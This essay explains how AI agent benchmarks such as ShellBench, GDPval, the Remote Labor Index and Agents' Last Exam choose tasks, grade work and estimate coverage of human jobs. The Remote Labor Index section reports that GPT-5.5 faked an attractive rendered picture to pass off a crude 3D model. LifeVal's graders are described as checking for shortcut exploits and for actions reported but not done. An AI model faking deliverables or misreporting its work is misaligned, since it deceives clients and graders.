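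### Ten million requests and 100 tasks

Arena users vote on answers they see on a screen, but many customers now use agents, which are models that carry out a job in several steps by reading files and operating software. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a test of such work, built from 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants agreed to share for research.

They first grouped requests with similar meanings and kept the 250 largest groups. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each group, judged 233 of the groups coherent and wrote a short scenario for each of those. Independent developers then turned scenarios into tasks with realistic files and simulated applications. Two people checked each set of files, and two senior reviewers had to approve each finished task.

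The final 100 tasks reflect what people asked for, but they are not a random sample of the requests. Every task counts equally, however many requests it represents, and requests outside the 250 largest groups are excluded. The reviewers also considered difficulty, using trial runs by two leading models. A 60% pass rate on ShellBench therefore does not mean that an agent would handle 60% of the original requests.

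In one task, the user wants a restaurant for four friends that evening and a short note naming the files used to decide on budget and timing. The agent has 180 files to search. An old web page lists one restaurant as open, but according to an email it is closed for a private event. Another restaurant has a table, but at the wrong branch. One friend can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and the user must be back online by 8:45.

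Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220 times, or 26%. A pass requires meeting all nine criteria, and 518 attempts failed only because the note didn't name every required source. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87%. The user did ask for the sources, so the failures are real, but a user who only wanted a restaurant would have been satisfied in far more than 26% of attempts. Similar criteria appear in 77 of the 100 tasks. The original requests are private, so outsiders cannot check how often real users ask for sources.

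All-or-nothing grading lowers scores generally. An agent that met each of eight criteria 95% of the time would pass only about 66% of tasks if the errors were independent.

ShellBench launched on 24 November 2026 with 12 models, five harnesses and 53,100 graded runs, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*. The December version of the paper covers 19 models and 84,600 runs. GPT-6 Astra leads in both with 62.5%, followed in December by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. With only 100 tasks, these gaps are too small to rank the three models, but Koc and colleagues estimate that an attempt cost $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

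ShellBench ran each task three times under the same settings. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. If every attempt had independently had the average 62.5% chance of success, those figures would have been about 95% and 24%. The model therefore does some tasks dependably and fails others nearly every time, so knowing which tasks it does dependably would help a customer more than knowing the average.

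More than half of the 721 criteria concern safety, such as keeping private details out of a reply. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still failed a safety criterion. This figure counts all failures equally, though some are much more serious than others. One criterion required the agent's plan for the day to cover a child's school pickup. Agents failed it in 76% of attempts, and an agent could fail simply by not mentioning the pickup.

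Another source of doubt is that GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. Human annotators agreed with it on 89.9% of 278 sampled decisions. They upheld 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so it may be somewhat too strict. Koc and colleagues did not compare human and model grades for whole tasks, where a single wrong decision can turn a pass into a fail.

### One model in five harnesses

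ShellBench's most unusual feature is that nearly every model ran in all five harnesses. These are the pass rates for five of the models:

| | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.1% | 63.7% |
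| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0% | 44.6% | 48.7% | 38.1% | 49.4% |

The harnesses scored almost the same, between 42.2% and 44.7%, when averaged over the 18 models that ran in all of them. OpenClaw, whose foundation led the study, came third. But these averages don't show how well a harness suits a particular model. The top-scoring model was GPT-6 Astra in Pi and Codex, Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes and Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenClaw.

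The best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart on the same harness, while the best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart with the same model. The choice of model therefore matters more when choosing between a strong model and a weak one. Among the five highest-scoring models, though, the typical gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses, so the harness mattered at least as much. Koc and colleagues caution that they picked these five by their scores, and that the pattern may not hold for strong models in general.

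The comparison also doesn't show what makes a harness work well, because prompts, tools and other software all change together. Some failures may have been technical. In Claude Code, 18.9% of Muse Wonder Full's attempts failed every criterion, possibly because no finished work reached the grader.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a much larger effect on a test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9%, at lower cost, in a harness that also preserved its internal reasoning between steps. A reader who saw only the lower score would have underestimated the model's ability.

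Scores also depend on the harness and the level of reasoning effort. The 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra is an average over five harnesses and three effort levels. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8%, but it reached 66.4% at its highest effort and 70.0% at that effort in the Pi harness. Most buyers will use one harness and one or two effort levels, so they should look up the score for that combination.

### Everyday tasks from a survey

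OpenAI used surveys instead of usage records to choose the everyday tasks in its *LifeVal* benchmark, such as finding childcare and filling in government forms. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (박정환, 2026), a post on a Korean forum for programmers, describes the process. OpenAI began with the American Time Use Survey and a similar collection of surveys from many countries, which record how people spend their days. It then asked 3,995 people how much they would want a personal assistant's help with various activities, and arrived at 169 tasks.

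The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), reports 148 tasks and more than 3,800 respondents, slightly different numbers from those in OpenAI's accompanying paper. By its account, the survey asked what people would pay for help, and the answers implied that American consumers would pay $1.7 trillion a year for an assistant that did these tasks perfectly. Willingness to pay is a reasonable way to find valuable tasks, but it gives more influence to people with more money and can undervalue tasks such as help with a benefits application, which may be worth a great deal to someone who can pay little for it.

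One task is to find three candidates for a full-time nanny job who know first aid, don't smoke and charge $25 to $30 an hour. Another is to summarise a cancer survivor's medical history for a new doctor. The model can use a browser and draw on earlier conversations and stored memories. Two graders based on GPT-5.6 then assess the work. One checks that the model completed the actions it reported, and the other gives a score of zero if the model exploited a technical shortcut. Human experts provide at least three rounds of review.

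| Model | Release | Average LifeVal score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

As 박정환 points out, these are average rewards and may include partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra may have fully completed fewer than 80.6% of the tasks. An attempt that met seven of eight equally weighted criteria would score 87.5% with partial credit but zero on ShellBench. Grading could therefore explain most of the difference between GPT-6 Astra's results on the two benchmarks.

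Scores on individual tasks can be much higher than the average. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026) lists 98.0% for organising flood volunteers and 93.1% for choosing a kindergarten after a move. OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks or the scoring code, and it has published results only for its own models. It also used LifeVal over the past year to decide what to improve. The rising scores are good evidence that its models got better at these tasks, but weaker evidence that they got better at everyday tasks OpenAI was not tracking.

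### Tasks that nobody brings

People mostly bring a system tasks they think it can do, and they are often wrong about what it can do. Usage records therefore underrepresent the tasks people assume it would fail, and collecting more records doesn't fix this. Some Arena visitors do try to make models fail, but someone with a real deadline has little reason to try a tool they expect to be useless.

Suppose people have as many letters to write as tax returns to complete, and a system succeeds with 90% of letters and 30% of returns. Its success rate on all this work would be 60%. But if people bring it 80% of their letters and only 10% of their returns, letters make up eight-ninths of the requests, and the success rate in the usage records is 83%. The records overstate how well the system would do on all the work people have, because users have already filtered out much of what it does badly.

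The filter also changes over time. As systems improve, people try harder tasks, so the success rate in the records may stay the same while ability rises. If people underestimate a system, the records will lack tasks it could do well.

An evaluator can correct for part of this by giving more weight to kinds of work that are underrepresented in the records. In the example, weighting letters and returns equally brings the estimate back to 60%, provided that the returns people bring are typical. If nobody brings any returns, weighting can't help, because there is no success rate to weight.

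ShellBench's designers rightly asked users not to disclose private information, but this probably left a similar gap, with fewer requests about illness, debt and family disputes.

*Unpaid Work in the AI Age* (Coyle, 2026) notes that government services and civic obligations are nearly 20 times more prominent in the AI interactions recorded by a study called ATLAS than in official time-use data. People may ask for help with bureaucracy because it is difficult and unpleasant, so the gap does not show that they bring only tasks they expect AI to do well. An evaluator who weighted tasks by requests would count this work about 20 times as heavily as one who weighted them by time, and neither weighting measures how much the help is worth to the person asking. LifeVal's designers tried to measure that by asking people directly, including about tasks they might never have thought of using AI for.

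## GDPval, a sample of tasks from 44 occupations

Evaluators who want to include work that nobody brings to an AI system can start from the jobs people do. OpenAI did this in GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Its designers began with the whole US economy and narrowed it down to individual assignments.

### From GDP to 1,320 tasks

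Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues began *GDPval* with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, which oddly puts private detectives in retail and concierges in real estate.

The researchers then looked for occupations that consist mostly of digital work. They had GPT-4o label each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not. They weighted the tasks by averaging O*NET's ratings for relevance, importance and frequency, and kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. Registered nurses met this threshold, but GDPval tests only the part of their job done on a computer.

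OpenAI took the five occupations with the highest total wages, meaning the combined pay of all their workers, from those left in each sector. An occupation with two million workers earning $40,000 a year ($80 billion) ranks above one with 200,000 workers earning $200,000 ($40 billion), so the list includes order clerks and customer service representatives as well as lawyers. The full list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) has only four retail occupations, so the total is 44 instead of 45. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

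For each occupation, OpenAI recruited people with at least four years' experience, and 14 years on average. Fewer than 10% of applicants passed the interview, background check, training and quiz. These experts wrote 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own work, or 1,320 in total. At least three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI used its models to flag any that looked too simple. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for five tasks per occupation, or 220 in total.

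Other researchers could repeat GDPval's selection of occupations, unlike the choice of subjects in GLUE or MMLU. The выбор of tasks was less systematic, because the experts chose which parts of their work to use instead of drawing them at random. Reviewers gave the tasks an average of 4.43 out of 5 for representativeness, which suggests that each one is realistic, but 30 realistic tasks can still miss much of an occupation. Every occupation has equal weight in the score, so concierges count as much as software developers.

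### A manual for a golf club

A conference poster for *GDPval* by Patwardhan and colleagues shows one task in full. The model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers a secondary membership that lets people stay on the property while they buy or build a home there, and the concierges handle the bookings. The model must make a PDF that explains the booking procedure step by step, with screenshots and professional branding, for use in print and on screen. It is given two Word files, one with the steps and one with the screenshots.

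The expert who wrote the task also produced a finished manual. A grader from the same occupation receives the request, the two Word files and two unlabeled PDFs, one by the expert and one by a model. The grader chooses the better PDF or declares a tie, and explains the choice in writing.

Somebody had already worked out the procedure and taken the screenshots before this task began. Putting the material in order and presenting it well still takes work, but it is probably not the hardest part of writing a manual. Layout can therefore decide which manual a grader prefers. A wrong step would matter more to the club's staff, but a grader would notice it only by checking the manual against the source files.

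### Two thousand hours of grading

For the published results, OpenAI ran each model three times on each of the 220 public tasks, and three experts graded each output. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took about 2,000 expert hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the graders' wages at about $47 an hour, or about $94,000 per model, but they think this understates what such experienced people cost.

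This effort makes the overall score fairly precise, but each occupation's result is based on five tasks. A law firm can't learn from repeated grading of those five how well a system would do other legal work.

The grading was also not fully blind, because the unlabeled outputs could still contain clues to which model wrote them. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned itself by name.

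To save money, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to imitate the experts. Its agreement with a human grader on one comparison is

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

where H is the human's verdict and A the automatic grader's. A verdict is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the expert's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The average was 66%, compared with 71% between two human experts.

The scale is generous, which makes the gap of 5 points look small. A program that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, because a tie is at most half a point from any verdict. The automatic grader's verdicts also matched experts' less closely on OpenAI's more capable models, in line with earlier findings that language models favour their own output. It couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as needing internet access. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental service and still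 recommends human experts.

### From 47.6% to 84.9%

In the first results, from September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Experts judged its work better than or as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and following instructions.

Scores rose quickly after that. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) put the top score in February 2026 at 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

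These figures combine wins and ties, which can hide a difference in quality. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% was 60% wins and 14% ties, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. If two equally good human experts competed and tied a fifth of the time, each would win 40% of comparisons and score 60%. A score of 84.9% means that graders usually liked the model's work at least as much as one professional's, but it doesn't measure how much of the work was free of serious mistakes.

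OpenAI asked a second group of experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good. They rated about 29% of the losses as bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. In about 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out how much time a model would save an expert who tries it once, checks the result and redoes the job if it falls short:

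expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Suppose an expert has a model try a task first, reviews its work, and does the task alone if that work isn't good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the model's working time, R the time needed to review its work, w its win rate and H the time the expert would need alone. GDPval puts H at 404 minutes and R at 109. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and needed about 4.5 minutes, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast as an expert, but an expert who used it this way would be only about 12% faster than one who worked without it. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the expert would take about an hour longer than without it.

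By the same formula, a model that won 84.9% of the time would reduce the total to about 175 minutes. Even a perfect model's work would take nearly two hours to check. The estimate understates the savings where an expert could repair a weak draft instead of starting again, and overstates them where the reviewer misses an expensive mistake. It is also sensitive to H. A summary table in the same paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for these tasks, and GPT-5 would save more with that figure.

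Recent scores are harder to compare with people's work. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported ratings on GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by Artificial Analysis, instead of a win rate against experts. Brand and Burnham explain that in the first version, Gemini 3 Pro compared the models' outputs with each other, and the comparisons included no human work.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2. On the usual rating scale, this means GPT-6 Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons. Yet it improved by about 90 points on AA-Briefcase, a test built from projects lasting several weeks. Artificial Analysis noticed that GPT-6 Astra took only 24 steps per GDPval task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have put less effort into work it could do.

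### Better instructions and missing context

Some of GPT-5's losses were easy to prevent. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert every document to images, look at each page and fix what was wrong. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, glaring errors fell to 64% of PowerPoint files, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. More reasoning effort also raised scores. The original result therefore understated what GPT-5 could do for a customer who knew what to ask for, though perhaps not for one who typed a request and accepted the first answer.

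In a second experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Requests at work are often short too, because colleagues share the background that GDPval's experts had to write down. The experiment used an earlier version of the public subset, so its win rates are not comparable with the main ones.

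In GDPval, the model gets one complete request and submits its work once, without asking questions or revising after feedback. Patwardhan and colleagues name this as a limit. They also excluded manual work and tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. They call the 44 occupations an initial cut of knowledge work.

Brand and Burnham, in a report published by the research group Epoch AI, add that the tasks are becoming outdated. More than half require research, usually on the live web, and about 5% are set in a period that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still ahead, so a model that can look up what happened has an unfair advantage over the expert. Because the 220 requests are public, developers can also use them to train their models.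 OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and that the training improved its results.

Brand and Burnham expect GDPval scores to rise as AI systems become more useful in practice. They think a near-perfect score would mean that professionals delegate more of their work to AI and check the results, as many programmers already do. In their view, the tasks are too self-contained for such a score to show that a model could take over these professionals' jobs.

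### Freelance projects that clients had paid for

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from a freelance market instead of a list of occupations. Freelancers on the platform Upwork had already completed most of its 240 projects. In one, a client supplies pictures of a pair of earbuds and asks for a 3D model and five animations of the product's features.

They started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and removed those that involve physical labour, need time before anyone can judge the result, or produce something that graders can't view in a web browser. That left 43 categories, of which 23 appear in the final set. They also excluded projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost an average of $633.

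Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's. They decide whether the model's work satisfies the client's brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority verdict counts, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. GPT-5 passed four. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%, including videos that lasted 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. The test itself was part of the problem because, according to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had only an hour per project and little relevant software installed.

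Mazeika and colleagues regard their evaluators' 94.4% agreement as high reliability, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because nearly every project failed. Two people who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The figure also can't be compared with the 71% for GDPval, where wins and losses were much closer to even.

By July 2026 the best rate was about six times as high. Clark (2026) reported it as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The models were better, but so was the setup in which they worked. Each could use over 30 professional applications for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project,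 or $150 for Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

The new results also gave better evidence on automatic grading than GDPval's agreement figures did. The Center for AI Safety built an agent that opens the files and judges them as a client would. It then adjusted the agent's passing threshold until the agent's pass rate on four older models matched the human one.

| | Pass rate, human evaluators | Pass rate, automatic judge |
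|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, but it made the newer ones look two to three times as capable as they were. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which agents still do poorly. An automatic judge can therefore help show which of two AI models is better, but measuring an absolute pass rate requires human evaluators, at least for work of this kind.

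### Professional work that a script can check

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both human graders and automatic judges in *Agents' Last Exam*. They grouped digital occupations from the US government's classification into 55 fields. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already finished, which had often taken days or weeks. The June 2026 version has 1,490 tasks, of which 323 were still awaiting a final quality check. Only 150 are public, to limit contamination.

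A program scores most of the tasks by comparing the agent's files with a hidden reference. Many tasks give no points unless the work meets a certain condition. For instance, instructions for a milling machine get zero if the tool would collide with something, and otherwise earn points for precision.

Having a program check work against a reference makes grading cheap and repeatable, but it restricts the choice of tasks. Sun and colleagues would accept an assignment to rebuild an existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters, but not one to design a role-playing game with monsters, which has no reference to check against. Much professional work is closer to the design assignment.

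Each agent has two results. The full pass rate is the share of tasks the agent got entirely right, and the average score includes partial credit. GPT-5.5, run in the Codex harness, had the highest full pass rate in June, at 24.0%. It passed 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks and none of the hardest.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a revised set of 122 public tasks, showed much higher results in November 2026.

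| | Full pass rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads the next two models by three tasks. Not all of the rise in scores since June comes from better models. On the earlier set of 147 tasks, archived in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2%. Each model ran in the same harnesses on both sets, so most of the 5-to-8-point difference between the sets probably comes from the change of tasks.

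### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85%, 24% and 6%

GPT-5.5 has results on all three benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare them without also comparing models.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts in 44 occupations | Finished freelance projects | Experts' finished projects in 55 fields |
| Typical output | Documents, slides, spreadsheets | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | Files that a program can check |
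| Time a person needs | Median 4 hours | Median 11.5 hours | Hours to weeks |
| Success | At least as good as the expert's work | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Full marks on every check |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% | 24.0% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have similar rules for success. In both, a person compares the model's work with a professional's, and the model succeeds if its work is at least as good. The Remote Labor Index's wording is slightly stricter, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 80 points.

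Length seems a more natural explanation, but the limited evidence counts against it as the main cause. Longer jobs offer more chances to go wrong, and Brand and Burnham suggested length as one reason for the low scores on freelance projects, along with the models' weakness in handling images and sound. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by the time that freelancers had needed, success did not fall with length and if anything rose slightly. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. The pattern is uncertain because there were so few successes.

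The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards visual and audio work, partly because graders had to be able to view or hear the results in a browser. The early agents' successes on the Index were often in writing reports, coding interactive charts, generating images or simple audio editing, and the first two are close to what GDPval tests. The available tools widened the gap. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and similar programs don't run on the Linux desktops that the agents used, so the agents had to use free alternatives that are often less capable.

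Agents' Last Exam differs more in what counts as success. On GDPval, a report with one wrong figure can still beat the expert's if it is better overall, but a grading program that requires every figure to match would fail it. GPT-5.5's average score on Agents' Last Exam in June was about 42% with partial credit, but its full pass rate was 24.0%.

Companies don't always make clear whether a score includes partial credit or counts only full passes. OpenAI reported 52.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Agents' Last Exam when it launched the model. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists the same model at 48.4% with partial credit and 30.3% for full passes, so OpenAI's figure almost certainly included partial credit. A customer who took it to mean that the model completes half of such jobs correctly would expect far too much.

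## How much of human work the benchmarks cover

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam are three of several dozen benchmarks that give AI agents work-like tasks. Two groups have used O*NET to estimate how much of human work such benchmarks cover together. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) found benchmark items in 56.5% of the broad fields of work. *A benchmark map of the US economy* (Mercor, October 2026) estimates that about 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. The two results are compatible because the groups defined coverage very differently.

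### Thirteen of 23 job families

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 items. They included only benchmarks in which an agent acts step by step in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and which contain at least some real work activities. This rules out exam-style tests such as MMLU.

Two taxonomies, both from O*NET, classify the items. The domain taxonomy starts with 23 job families and branches into 743 occupations and 5,806 tasks that involve computer use. One path through it runs from business and financial operations to accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. The skill taxonomy has four broad categories, such as "interacting with others", which divide into nine groups and then 41 activities. An item can belong in several places, since preparing a journal entry also involves getting information and working with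 a computer.

Their coverage formula is a simple fraction:

coverage = different paths that the items reach / all paths in the taxonomy

The result depends on how far down the tree a path goes. Every domain figure that Wang and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/23, so they evidently counted whole job families instead of occupations or tasks. The 56.5% is 13 families out of 23, and the 85.4% they report for skills is 35 activities out of 41. A single item is enough for a family to count as covered, so one request to draft a lease would count as covering all legal work. The skills figure is higher because the same activity occurs in many occupations.

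To save money, they labelled a sample of 10,288 items, drawing small batches from the larger benchmarks until new batches added almost nothing. GPT-5 read each item together with the taxonomy and listed every path that applied. It found a valid domain for 91.2% of the items and a valid skill for 95.5%. People then checked some of its labels. The main text describes 90 items and two annotators, with agreement of 90.9% on domains and 89.3% on skills. An appendix instead describes 20 items from each benchmark and three annotators, with agreement of 92% on domains and 93% on skills. The annotators in the appendix judged labels that GPT-5 had already chosen, which probably produced more agreement than labelling from scratch would have. Some items are ambiguous, such as a request to build a music recommendation system, which could belong to media or to computing.

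A labeling error rate of about 10% would have little effect on an estimate of how many items concern computing. It matters more for coverage, because one wrong label can make an untested family look tested, so the count of 13 tested families may be too high.

### Where the items are

Most of the items involve computing and mathematics, a job family that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better programming can speed up work in other fields, but they found very few items in several job families whose work is largely digital.

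| Job family | Digital share of the work | Share of benchmark items |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

They attribute this to convenience. A programming task is easy to state in words, and a program can check the answer. But a manager's decision may have no clear goal, and it can take months to learn whether it was good.

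The items also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers. According to the paper, these account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation's workers are weighted by how important the skill is to their work. The average share across all 41 skills is 2.4%, so neither is unusually rare in human work. The shortage of items that involve dealing with other people is more serious, because nearly every job includes some of that.

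GDPval had the widest coverage of any single benchmark. Its 220 public tasks covered 11 of the 23 job families and 24 of the 41 skills. GAIA, a set of 466 questions for AI assistants, also covered 11 families, but only 11 skills. SWE-bench has 2,294 items, all of them repairs to existing software, and covered three families. The Remote Labor Index covered five families, but Wang and colleagues had only nine of its 240 projects to label, so its true coverage could be much higher.

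A benchmark can include tasks from a family of work without representing that family well. Outside computing, business and office work, most of the tasks that agents attempted had six steps or fewer, counting a run of clicks with one purpose as one step.

### 924 of 18,797 tasks

Mercor counted individual tasks. It chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each item to as many O*NET tasks as seemed to fit. A task counts as covered if at least five items match it. The 29 benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered, and 208 of 923 occupations meet that threshold. Covered occupations average about four covered tasks each, while O*NET lists about 20 tasks for a typical occupation.

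| | Wang and colleagues | Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 43 | 29 |
| What they counted | 23 job families and 41 skills | 18,797 tasks |
| Items needed for coverage | 1 | 5 |
| Result | 56.5% of families, 85.4% of skills | 4.9% of tasks, about 10% of working hours |

Most of the difference comes from the unit of counting. In Mercor's study, five items about drafting contracts would cover one of the 22 tasks that O*NET lists for lawyers, and none of the tasks of a court clerk. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one such item covers lawyers, clerks and everyone else in the legal family. Regrouping Mercor's results by family puts a covered occupation in 16 of 22 families, or 73%. This is higher than the 56.5% from Wang and colleagues, even though Mercor used a stricter threshold and fewer benchmarks.

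Mercor's figure for job families is higher partly because of how it chose benchmarks. It limited the number per job family so that software engineering and research would not dominate the list. It also required realistic work and at least 25 public items, and it excluded benchmarks that the best models had saturated.

The estimate for working hours needs one more ingredient, the time that people spend on each task. O*NET asks workers how often they do a task, but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, filled the gap by asking a language model which of two tasks takes longer each time someone does it. A computer then looked for durations that agree with those answers and add up to a normal working day. The share of time for each task is

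time share = (times per day × hours each time) / hours in the working day

A three-minute task done ten times a day takes half an hour, or about 6% of an eight-hour day. The choice of weights can greatly change a result. By an earlier method, a language model could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take only 16% of the therapist's time.

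Mercor estimates that the covered tasks make up 4.9% of the list but about 10% of working hours. This fits its finding that tasks are more likely to be covered if they belong to an occupation with a large total wage bill. For example, there are many benchmark items for lawyers' tasks but hardly any for those of legal secretaries, although language models could help with both.

### How far to trust the 90%

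Mercor has a commercial interest in how much of human work the benchmarks cover. It connects experts in hundreds of professions with AI developers, and its own APEX benchmarks are among the 29. A large gap in testing is a reason to hire more experts to write tests, and the company says on the map's page that it hopes to help fill such gaps. Enough of the method is public for others to check it, but they cannot see all the APEX items.

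Mercor calls the results provisional and gives several reasons why they may understate coverage. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, and Mercor cannot tell how much the missing ones would add. The limit per job family lowers the figure for fields with many benchmarks, such as software engineering. Leaving out saturated benchmarks may hide coverage of tasks that models already do well.

Labelling errors could have the opposite effect. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a national survey of workers with measures that researchers derive from chat logs, and found that the chat-log measures tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that occur in many occupations. If Mercor's labelling model did the same, some tasks would reach five items without really being tested. Mercor compared its labels with those of human experts, but only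 on the APEX benchmarks.

The largest problem with the 90% figure is that it is a percentage of 18,797 tasks, including some that nobody buys a language model to do, such as cutting hair and laying bricks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) starts from nearly the same list and keeps only tasks that people can do on a computer and do more than once a month, in occupations that mainly use computers. That leaves 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Wang and colleagues used a looser rule and kept 5,806 tasks.

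| Tasks in the denominator | Number | Highest possible share for 924 covered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All of O*NET | 18,797 | 4.9% |
| Tasks involving computer use | 5,806 | 15.9% |
| Regular tasks in mainly computer-based occupations | 2,131 | 43.4% |

The shares in the last two rows are upper limits, because some of the 924 tasks may not be on the shorter lists. Even so, most of the digital work in the second row has no real coverage. That matters more to a software buyer than the 90%, much of which is physical work.

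### Tasks that O*NET leaves out

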